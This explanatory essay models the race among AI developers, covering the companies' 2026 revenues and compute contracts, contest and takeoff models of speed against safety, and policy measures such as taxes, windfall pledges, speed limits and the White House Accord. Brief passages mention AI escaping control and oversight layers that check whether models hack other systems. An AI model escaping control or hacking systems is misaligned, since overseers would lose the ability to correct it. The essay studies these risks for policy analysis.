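Some developers have entered the race since 2023 and others have left. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and DeepSeek started in China the same year. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, Amazon hired leading people from Adept, and Google hired leading people from Character.AI. All three start-ups then turned to narrower products. Unlike departures in Loury's patent race, these departures probably changed the remaining developers' chances of winning relative to one another, because a single large company hired the people who left each start-up.

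Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. OpenAI took in $10 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). It is on track to use up another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

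Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that it cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion. Anthropic has also signed seven contracts for computing power worth $630 billion in total. It can't cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, which equals more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

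Most of Anthropic's contracts are therefore advance costs, the kind that allow fast rivals to keep a developer out of the race. The money wouldn't all be wasted if Anthropic lost, because it could still use the computing power to serve customers. Spending on computing power also overstates a developer's speed, because some of that power serves customers and only the part used for research speeds up development.

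Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* lists agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX for more than ten gigawatts of new capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites the SpaceX deal as an example of how much frontier models cost to train.

Selling to a rival can weaken a developer's reason to race. Suppose F would gain 60 if it won and 30 if D won, because D would then buy much more computing power from it. If D and E are racing, F's effective valuation is about 43, just below their total speed of 44.4, so F stays out and sells to D. Income that F would get whoever won doesn't affect this decision. Since Anthropic must pay most of its bills whether or not it wins, its suppliers may care less about its success than the size of the contracts suggests, provided it could still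 pay after losing.

### What second place is worth

OpenAI's revenue shows that AI development hasn't been winner-take-all so far. If revenue fairly measured what a company gains from its position, being first would be worth the $6.8 billion a quarter by which the leader's revenue exceeds OpenAI's, rather than the leader's full $16.8 billion. OpenAI's loss doesn't show that second place is worthless, because much of its spending goes toward AI it hasn't built yet.

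Income for the losers can slow the race or speed it up, depending on whether they have to race to get it. Suppose every loser can copy the winner and get 60 percent of what it would have got by winning, even if it never raced. The valuations of D, E and F then fall from 100, 80 and 60 to 40, 32 and 24. All three still take part, but their total speed falls from 51.1 to 20.4.

Now suppose that the second developer to finish also gets a prize, that later finishers get nothing, and that the losers continue their attempts until one of them succeeds. If two equal developers value first place at 100 and second place at 50, their total speed is 25, half of what it would be without the second prize. The loser is sure to come second, so the second prize only reduces what a developer gains by winning. With three equal developers, the second prize raises total speed from 66.7 to 75, because two of them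 would still be competing for it after the first had won.

When developers are unequal, a second prize also lowers how much a developer must value first place to enter the race. If second place is worth half as much as first to every developer, D, E and F run at a total of about 58. Another developer would then join if first place were worth more than about 33 to it, compared with 51 without the second prize, so G, which values first place at 40, also races.

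The AI market looks more like this second case. OpenAI earns its $10 billion because it has built models nearly as good as the leader's, which it couldn't have done without racing. So the runner-up's high earnings are a poor reason to expect a slower race or fewer developers.

### How a short lead could last

Today's revenue measures only a lead's current value. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind for good. The usual reason, which Shulman and Armstrong also gave, is that AI might start to improve itself.

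At least one developer has built its plans around this possibility. Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop," or having AI improve AI, according to Mowshowitz, and the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies have to list possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic expects than the plan itself.

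A lead might also last without self-improving AI. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, models a leading and a following economy that both have AGI. Better technology is used more widely, which produces lessons that improve it further and income that pays for more hardware. These feedbacks widen the gap between the economies, while imitation narrows it. If imitation closes 30 percent of the gap each year, the gap shrinks when the feedbacks add 20 percent but grows without limit when they add 40 percent, however small it was at first.

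Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, and both outcomes were common enough to count as robust possibilities. A follower also gains much more by acting early, while the gap is small. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly and always works as intended. It also models economies rather than companies. Rival companies can hire one another's engineers and buy from the same chip makers, so a company's lead is probably easier to erode than an economy's.

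Strong feedback should make the leader's revenue grow faster than the follower's. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters, while Anthropic's grew by 45 percent. Anthropic's lead therefore narrowed from about 1.74 times OpenAI's revenue to 1.68 times. One quarter is weak evidence, but it shows no sign of a runaway lead.

The leader doesn't depend on past sales to pay for its growth either. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while a single funding round in May raised $65 billion, according to Tully. A follower can raise money in the same way as long as investors think it could still win. If investors stopped believing that, the feedback Sytsma describes could begin quickly.

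Even a small chance that the lead will be decisive can account for most of the value a developer places on being first. Suppose first place is normally worth 20 more than second, but 1,000 more if the lead lasts. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance of a lasting lead values being first at 118, while one that sees a 1 percent chance values it at about 30. Two developers of the first kind would run at a combined pace of 59 and keep out any number of the second kind. Who takes part could therefore depend more on what developers believe about AI progress than on their costs or skill.

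### Firms that trade safety for speed

A developer can also go faster by spending less on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom," a catastrophe that hits every firm.

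In one contest model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and doom is more likely once it does. A firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

A simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose n identical firms compete in a lottery contest, and doom is ten times as bad for each of them as winning is good. Reaching AGI then has a positive expected value only if the risk of doom is below 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent. Suppose also that the risk is 20 percent when the winner spends everything on speed, and otherwise 20 percent times the square root of the fraction it spends on speed. In equilibrium, the risk of doom is

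m/(m + 5.5), where m = 1 − 1/n.

With two firms, each spends 17 percent of its resources on speed, and the risk is 8.3 percent. With three, each spends 29 percent and the risk is 10.8 percent, so the critical number of firms lies between two and three. With five, the risk is 12.7 percent.

With three firms and a safe win worth 1, the winner's expected payoff is −0.19 and each loser's is −1.08. As in Tan's suicide region, winning is bad but losing is worse. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit firms "whether they're in the market or not." The new element is that the number of firms can determine whether they are in this position.

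Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda think the model helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while building it. Anthropic, for example, tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a company that expected to gain from reaching AGI could issue the same warning, so it doesn't show which side of the critical number the industry is on.

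When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The risk of doom falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they can use enough of the extra resources for safety, but it rises if there are more.

The result about the number of firms depends on the industry's total resources staying fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a year or two if chips are scarce, since an entrant then has to take them from somebody else. Over a longer period, entrants bring new investors, and chip makers expand production, so a race with more firms would also have more resources.

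### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan estimates how much competition shortens the takeoff period, the last stage of AI development. This period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab has its own supply of computing power, which doubles every six months. The lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, chooses a fixed share for research on making AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

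Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress, though the pace also rises as AI gets better at research. At full speed, labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research and the takeoff takes 18 months. If they cut that share to 25 percent, the takeoff still takes only 22 months.

The danger is highest near the end of the takeoff. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole takeoff to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The value of a month, V, is how much H would fall if every lab were delayed by one more month.

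One winner gets a commercial prize. A lab that arrives after T months wins it with probability

e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all labs),

where κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan sets it to 0.075, so a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time. The race isn't winner-take-all, since a lab that survives but loses still gets a quarter of what the winner gets.

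When there are three labs, arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.75 percent of a lab's expected payoff. Of this, 0.25 comes from getting the payoff earlier and 2.5 from a better chance at the prize. The cost is a higher risk of catastrophe, but a single lab's haste raises H by only V/3, because the other two labs' AIs become no more dangerous. Each lab therefore speeds up until V/3 is 2.75 percent, or V is about 8.3 percent. For N labs that discount the future at rate r a month, the condition is

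V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half.

If a common rule set the same research share for all labs, speeding up would not change anyone's chance of winning. The labs would gain only the 0.25 percent from an earlier payoff and would bear the whole increase in danger. The best rule for them would therefore slow research until V fell to 0.25 percent.

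Gan also removes each cause of haste separately. In one case, the labs draw lots for the prize. In the other, they still compete for it, but each lab takes into account all the danger its research adds for the three labs combined.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete, but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
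| Labs draw lots for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest accounts for 27 points, or 39 percent. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction and shared risk for 35 percent. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize.

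The contest also accounts for most of the 51 months lost by racing instead of following the common rule. Removing the contest adds 37 months if this is done first and about 32 if it is done second.

The contest explains less of the difference in risk when full speed is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average, and shared risk explains the other 56 percent.

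### What the calibration assumes

The 18 months are an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which is also the source of the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan then chose κ so that three competing labs would put exactly 50 percent of their computing power into research, as they do in the 18-month case. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make well-informed labs race that fast, and how much they would slow down under a common rule, but it can't show that a race would take 18 months.

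This method attributes to the contest any haste that early payoffs and shared risk don't explain, so it overstates the prize's importance if labs are racing because they think the danger is small. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, early payoffs and shared risk alone would push labs past a 50 percent research share, and no value of κ fits. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't specifically about a fast takeoff, but a lab that believed them would race at this speed even without a prize.

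The calibration also fails if the takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months. In Gan's model, the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe then falls within fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and a lab avoids more danger by hurrying. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. The median forecasts Gan cites for the takeoff run from 9 to 18 months, so one shorter than 13 months is plausible. If κ stays at 0.075, labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most they can, and finish a 12-month takeoff in 9.4 months.

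Two other assumptions can also make it impossible to fit κ. In the baseline, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. No value of κ fits if the pause would leave that chance above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful AI in use rather than from training more powerful AI.

The 69-month figure depends less on how long the takeoff would last at full speed. If that is anywhere from 9 to 36 months, the common rule stretches the takeoff to between 63 and 84 months. But in all these cases, computing power doubles every six months and is almost 3,000 times as large after 69 months. Companies might not keep buying chips at that rate if they could use almost none of them for research, and the takeoff would then last longer. A rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months would give a takeoff of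 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive. If safety research were 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would respond by raising their research share to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

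### Why the models disagree about adding a developer

In the lottery contest, equal developers slow down as others join them, but the labs in Gan's model speed up. They put 11 percent of their computing power into research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four. The takeoff shortens from 27.7 months with two labs to 18 with three and 14.6 with four.

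The difference comes from what a developer gives up when it goes faster. In the lottery contest, it gives up 1 unit of payoff for each unit of speed, however many rivals it has. In Gan's model, it gives up safety. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so when a fourth lab joins, each lab's AI becomes a quarter less dangerous and each lab gives up less safety by speeding up.

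The table shows this using Gan's formulas. A lab keeps speeding up until the value of a month reaches the level in one of the last two columns, so a higher figure there means a faster lab, up to the limit of 95 percent.

| Labs | Gain from arriving a month sooner | Speeds up until V reaches (danger divided among labs) | Speeds up until V reaches (same danger from every lab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
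| 3 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The gain from arriving sooner hardly changes with the number of labs. The extra haste in the third column comes almost entirely from dividing the danger by the number of labs. If the danger from each lab's AI doesn't depend on how many labs there are, labs slow down once there are more than three, much as they do in the lottery contest. Gan finds that the total danger still rises with each added lab, up to the five he considers, because more AIs could go wrong.

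The second assumption seems more natural if any lab's AI could escape control on its own, since one more competitor wouldn't make the existing AIs safer. But if all labs use similar methods, their AIs might fail in the same circumstances, so an extra lab would add little danger. The truth could lie between the two columns.

The models also differ on whether a larger field brings the technology sooner when each developer slows down. In the lottery contest it does, because every additional developer adds another chance of early success. In Gan's model, arrival dates don't depend on luck and equal labs all finish together, so if each lab slows down, the technology arrives later, however many labs there are. The lottery contest is the better guide to an AI breakthrough that depends on an unpredictable idea, while Gan's model is better for one that mainly needs a known amount of computing power.

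### Which developer sets the pace

The labs in Gan's model are identical, as are the firms in most models of this kind. Such a model can compare a race among three developers with a race among four, but it can't represent a fourth that is weaker than the rest. In the lottery contest, going from three equal developers to four raises total speed by 12.5 percent. Adding a developer with a valuation of 52 to D, E and F raises total speed by only 0.6 percent, because that valuation is just above the participation threshold of 51.1. A developer with a valuation of 50 stays out, so total speed doesn't change.

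The same is true of departures. Total speed falls by 13 percent without F, by 24 percent without E (even though G enters), and by 28 percent without D. Start-ups that leave because the threshold has risen above their valuations were probably contributing little speed by the end, so their departure would have slowed the race very little, and much less than the loss of a leader would.

Small changes in valuation show the opposite pattern. A 10 percent rise in D's valuation increases total speed by 2.4 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the same rise in E's and 4.0 percent for F's. When D's valuation rises, E and F slow down and cancel about half of the speed D adds. When F's rises, D hardly slows down, and D and E together cancel only about a quarter of the speed F adds.

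A rich new owner can therefore speed up the race without changing the number of developers. If a company with cheap computing power takes over F and raises F's valuation from 60 to 90, total speed rises from 51.1 to 59.5. SpaceX's ownership of xAI could have a similar effect, unless SpaceX would rather rent its computing power to Anthropic.

A merger between two developers usually slows the race, but it can also speed it up. If E and F merged and the new company had E's valuation of 80, total speed would fall to 44.4. If the merger cut costs enough to give the new company a valuation above about 104, the race would be faster with two developers than with three.

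It is not possible to tell from the companies' accounts which developers are close to the threshold. OpenAI's losses could come from a developer that values being first very highly or from one that is barely worth keeping in the race. How the companies respond to one another is more informative. In the basic race, a developer that is more likely to lose than to win slows down when a rival becomes keener to be first. But OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half of 2026, while Anthropic was signing enormous contracts and Google was raising money to expand. At most one of the three can have a better than even chance of winning. If all three are speeding up at once, the most likely explanation is that the prize has grown for all of them, or that running costs are a large enough share of their costs that they speed up when their rivals do.

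## What taxes, shared prizes, entry barriers and speed limits would do

A government may want to slow the race so that safety research can catch up, or to have fewer developers in it, because each one builds an AI that could go wrong. A measure that serves one aim can work against the other. As an example, developers D, E, F, G and H value being first at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. With no measure, only D, E and F race, their total speed is 51.1, and the expected wait for advanced AI is 2 years.

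### Taxes and public purchases

If a government takes half of what the winner gains by being first, every valuation halves. Total speed also halves, to 25.5, and the expected wait doubles to 3.9 years. F's valuation falls to 30, but the participation threshold falls with it, so the same three developers race and each wins as often as before.

Naudé and Dimitri recommended taxing AI to reduce competition for AGI. An equal tax drives developers out if they face an obstacle that doesn't shrink with the prize. With a fixed cost of 1, for instance, F would race before the tax but not after it, because the tax cuts its expected gain from 1.3 to 0.7. If developers discount the future at 15 percent a year, the tax also removes F and cuts total speed from 42.7 to 17.5.

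In Naudé and Dimitri's own model, only the team with the highest competition coefficient invests, so a tax changes the number of teams only if it makes that team drop out. In the earlier example with coefficients of 60 and 40, taxing half the prize cuts the first team's investment from 60 to 10. A tax of 60 percent or more leaves nobody in the race.

A tax on profits may change nothing. If developers can deduct what they spend on racing, and losers get a refund, a 50 percent tax halves both the prize and the cost of speed, so each developer's best speed stays the same.

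A government could also tax speed, for example through a charge on computing power. Suppose all five developers would gain 100 by winning and differ only in what a unit of speed costs them, which ranges from 1 for D to 5 for H, with G at 2.5. A charge of 2 per unit cuts total speed to 20.8 but brings G into the race, because G's cost per unit is then only 1.5 times D's, down from 2.5 times.

Naudé and Dimitri's other recommended policy is public procurement, in which a government buys the technology. If the government adds a bonus of 20 to whatever the winner would gain anyway, the same three developers race, but total speed rises to 64.9. If the government is instead the only permitted buyer and pays the winner 50, all five developers have a valuation of 50, provided speed costs them all the same. All five then race, and total speed falls to 40.

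A tax works differently in Gan's model of the AI takeoff, where going faster increases the danger rather than the developers' spending. Taxing half of everything the labs stand to gain would change nothing, because it would also halve what they stand to lose in a catastrophe. A tax on the commercial prize alone would slow them down. In one of Gan's tests, where the prize is reduced by the equivalent of a two-thirds tax, the labs cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 8 percent. The takeoff lengthens from 18 to about 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

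Taxing the prize could also reduce spending on safety. Suppose a winner that spends s on safety has a 1/(1 + s) chance of an accident that destroys the prize. If a tax cut the prize from 100 to 50, the winner would reduce its safety spending from 9 to about 6, and the risk of an accident would rise from 10 to 14 percent. A government could avoid this effect by making safety spending deductible, but companies would then have a reason to describe other research as safety research.

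### Sharing the prize

When losers get part of the prize, each developer's valuation of being first falls by the amount it would receive if it lost. It falls further if the winner has to fund the payments. Suppose the winner pays 10 to each of the other four developers, whether or not they raced. The winner then pays out 40 and gives up the 10 it would have received for losing, so every valuation falls by 50. Only D and E still race, at a total speed of 18.8.

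If the winner had to pay only those who had raced, F, G and H could each run at a token speed to collect the money. The race would be nearly as slow, but it would nominally have five participants.

Bova and colleagues study the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under it, firms promise in advance that whichever of them makes extremely large profits from AI will donate a fixed share to good causes. Since the causes get the money whoever wins, the donated share doesn't add to how much a firm values being first. A pledge of half the prize therefore slows D, E and F to 25.5, just as the tax did.

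Developers may prefer the pledge to a tax because they may care about the causes. D's expected gain from racing would fall from 24 to 12, so D would sign if it valued the donation at 12 or more. F would give up only 0.7, so D, the leader, is likely to be the hardest to persuade.

Bova and colleagues add the windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the earlier case of two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the risk of disaster is 80 percent without the clause. If each firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents and both pledge 87 percent of the windfall, the winner chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.65 even though it gives away most of the prize, because it would otherwise probably lose everything.

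Firms therefore gain most from the windfall clause when the race is most dangerous. Two firms that don't yet know their capabilities, which can range from 0 to 2, would pledge the whole windfall if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With five firms, 33 cents would be enough. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every firm signs, so that no firm gives up profits while its rivals keep theirs.

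They also conclude that firms would have no reason to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead, but a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway would have one, because the clause takes part of its profit and gives it no extra safety in return. In the two-firm example, the leader is that far ahead in 56 percent of races. The leader might also be hard to hold to its promise, since a company with transformative AI could have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

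### Entry barriers, mergers and speed limits

A license fee of 2 would keep F out and lower total speed to 44.4, as would any other fixed cost of that size. Raising the fee to 7 would not lower total speed further, because D and E would still make a profit and the fee doesn't affect how fast they go once they enter.

If D and E merge and the merged company keeps D's valuation of 100, total speed falls to 38.7, which is slow enough for G to enter, so the race still has three participants. If the merged company instead values being first at 180, because it combines most of what D and E each hoped to gain, it races against F alone at a total speed of 45. Its valuation would have to be about 343 for the race to be as fast as before the merger.

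A speed limit, by contrast, brings more developers into the race. Under a limit of 10, D, E and F all run at 10 and G joins at 4.6, for a total speed of 34.6. F speeds up from 7.6 to 10 because its rivals are slower. A limit of 4 would also bring in H, and the total speed would be 17.9.

| Measure | Who races | Total speed | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | D, E, F | 51.1 | 2.0 years |
| Tax of half the prize | D, E, F | 25.5 | 3.9 years |
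| Charge of 2 per unit of speed | D, E, F, G | 20.8 | 4.8 years |
| Government pays the winner 50 instead of the usual prize | all five | 40.0 | 2.5 years |
| Winner pays 10 to each other developer | D, E | 18.8 | 5.3 years |
| Entry cost of 2 | D, E | 44.4 | 2.3 years |
| D and E merge, valuation 100 | merged company, F, G | 38.7 | 2.6 years |
| D and E merge, valuation 180 | merged company, F | 45.0 | 2.2 years |
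| Speed limit of 10 | D, E, F, G | 34.6 | 2.9 years |

Anything that holds back the leaders lowers the participation threshold, which lets weaker developers take part. Speed limits therefore suit a government that worries mainly about haste. Entry costs suit one that worries mainly about the number of AIs that could go wrong, but they remove the developers that add the least speed. Of the measures in the table, only the payments to losers both slow the race a great deal and reduce the number of developers in it.

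Developers would disagree about these measures. The speed limit of 10 lowers D's expected gain from 24 to 18.9 but raises E's from 10.5 to 13.1 and F's from 1.3 to 7.3. A company's support for a speed limit may therefore show only that it isn't the leader.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent agreement among AI companies contains none of these measures. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of oversight:

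- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start."

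Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race because it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI, so each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety research, but the labs would then race faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the share used for research on making AI more capable would rise from 50 to 75 percent, which is all the rest. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on research.

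Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab could still choose its own speed. For the five developers, audits are a fixed cost, which would matter only to a developer as close to the threshold as F.

Gan's argument leaves out one way the Accord might slow development. A strict auditor could find a problem that takes months to fix, and the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. If auditors delayed all the labs by about the same amount, the effect would resemble that of a common rule. But each company chooses how to carry out the Accord, and nothing in it requires companies to publish the audit results, so a lab couldn't easily tell whether its rivals' auditors were equally strict.

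### Restraint by one laboratory

If D alone limits its speed to 10, it slows by 15 units, but total speed falls by only 8.7, to 42.4, because E and F speed up. D's expected gain falls from 24 to 13.6. Compared with a limit on everyone, this reduces total speed by about half as much, and D loses twice as much.

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves even less. If one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level the best common rule would set, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. It would fall to 6 percent if all three labs made that cut. If one lab instead cuts its share to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

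The main reason is that the other two labs produce two thirds of the danger. If they kept their speed unchanged, the strictest restraint on one lab's part would lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 61 percent. They slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent. With the restrained lab nearly out of the contest, each of them already has an even chance at the prize and gains slightly less from arriving sooner.

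Rivals may also speed up. In Gan's model, their response to a small restraint depends on the ratio of the prize to what a lab keeps even if it loses. With three labs, rivals slow down if this ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three. Gan sets it at exactly three, so a small restraint has almost no effect on rivals' speed.

Under the strictest restraint, the lab would finish about four years after its rivals and win the prize about 1 percent of the time. A promise by all three labs to go slowly would be better for everyone, but each lab would then gain by breaking it.

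### Publishing research

Gan finds that if all labs published their capability findings at once, they would slow down to the pace of the best common rule, even without a speed limit. They would share a single frontier, so no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's AI more dangerous, including its own, so it could no longer leave most of the added danger to its rivals.

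Real publication would fall short of this. A lab can publish late and keep its head start until then, and it can keep its most valuable findings secret. Gan's model also includes only the danger of losing control over AI. It leaves out the risk that publishing everything could help people misuse a powerful system.

The labs with the most to publish have the least reason to publish it. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) analyze a theoretical model in which each team chooses whether to release its AI model. A release brings the team outside improvements and makes recruiting easier, but it also helps rivals. Each team wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind, so it releases its model if it would gain more progress from the release than its best rival would.

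Suppose the leading team is at 100, the second at 95 and the third at 70, and a release improves a team's own position by 4. If the leader's release would also move the second team up by 10, the leader would go from 5 ahead to 1 behind, so it keeps its model closed. The other teams may learn little from the third team's model. If its release moves each of them up by 1, the third team's gap to the leader shrinks from 30 to 27, so it releases its model.

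An AI company's openness may therefore reflect its place in the race more than its principles. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act exempts open models from some requirements regardless of a team's place in the race. In this example, an exemption worth 1 to a team wouldn't persuade the leader, which would need more than 6 in extra benefits to prefer a release if it counts a smaller lead as a loss. The third team would release its model even without the exemption.

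Mladenovic and colleagues also give conditions under which teams' equilibrium choices produce the most total progress even though some models stay closed. But by their own formula, opening one more model would always raise the total if releases help anyone. Whether a government should want a higher total depends on whether it sees faster progress as a benefit or a danger.

Voluntary releases by weaker teams differ from the publication that slows the race in Gan's model, because the leaders still keep their findings private. Such releases could even speed up the race if they help weaker teams stay in it.

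### Foreign developers and enforcement

The six companies that signed the Accord are all American, and a US tax or speed limit might not apply to a developer in China. Suppose the speed limit of 10 applies to everyone except E. E then runs at 20, a little faster than without any limit, while D and F run at 10 and G stays out. Total speed is 40, compared with 34.6 when the limit applies to everyone. Compared with having no limit, E's chance of winning rises from 36 to 50 percent, and D's falls from 49 to 25 percent.

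A tax that exempts E can reduce the number of developers, as Naudé and Dimitri expected. If the government takes half the prize from everyone except E, F drops out, total speed is 30.8, and E wins 62 percent of the time. A government that cares which country wins may find this worse than no tax.

A tax on the prize also has less effect on a developer that races because it fears a rival. A developer that values its own win at 50 and its rival's at −50 has a valuation of 100, the difference between the two. Taxing away half the prize lowers that only to 75, because the tax doesn't change the −50.

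For any rule to work, cheating must be detectable. If the others obey the speed limit of 10, D can raise its expected gain from 18.9 to 25.4 by secretly running at 25. Gan's common rule would be especially hard to check, because labs use the same chips for research and for serving customers. An inspector would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to enforce, but it would also restrict services to customers.

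Companies that agreed on a common pace among themselves could face challenges under competition law. The speed limit of 10 raises the developers' combined expected gain from about 36 to 40, so a regulator might reasonably suspect them of agreeing to it for profit. Gan notes that even meetings to set standards under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, although those standards cover safety controls, not speed. US Justice Department guidance allows some joint ventures and standard-setting to be judged case by case, and Gan suggests treating agreements on safety or the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output.
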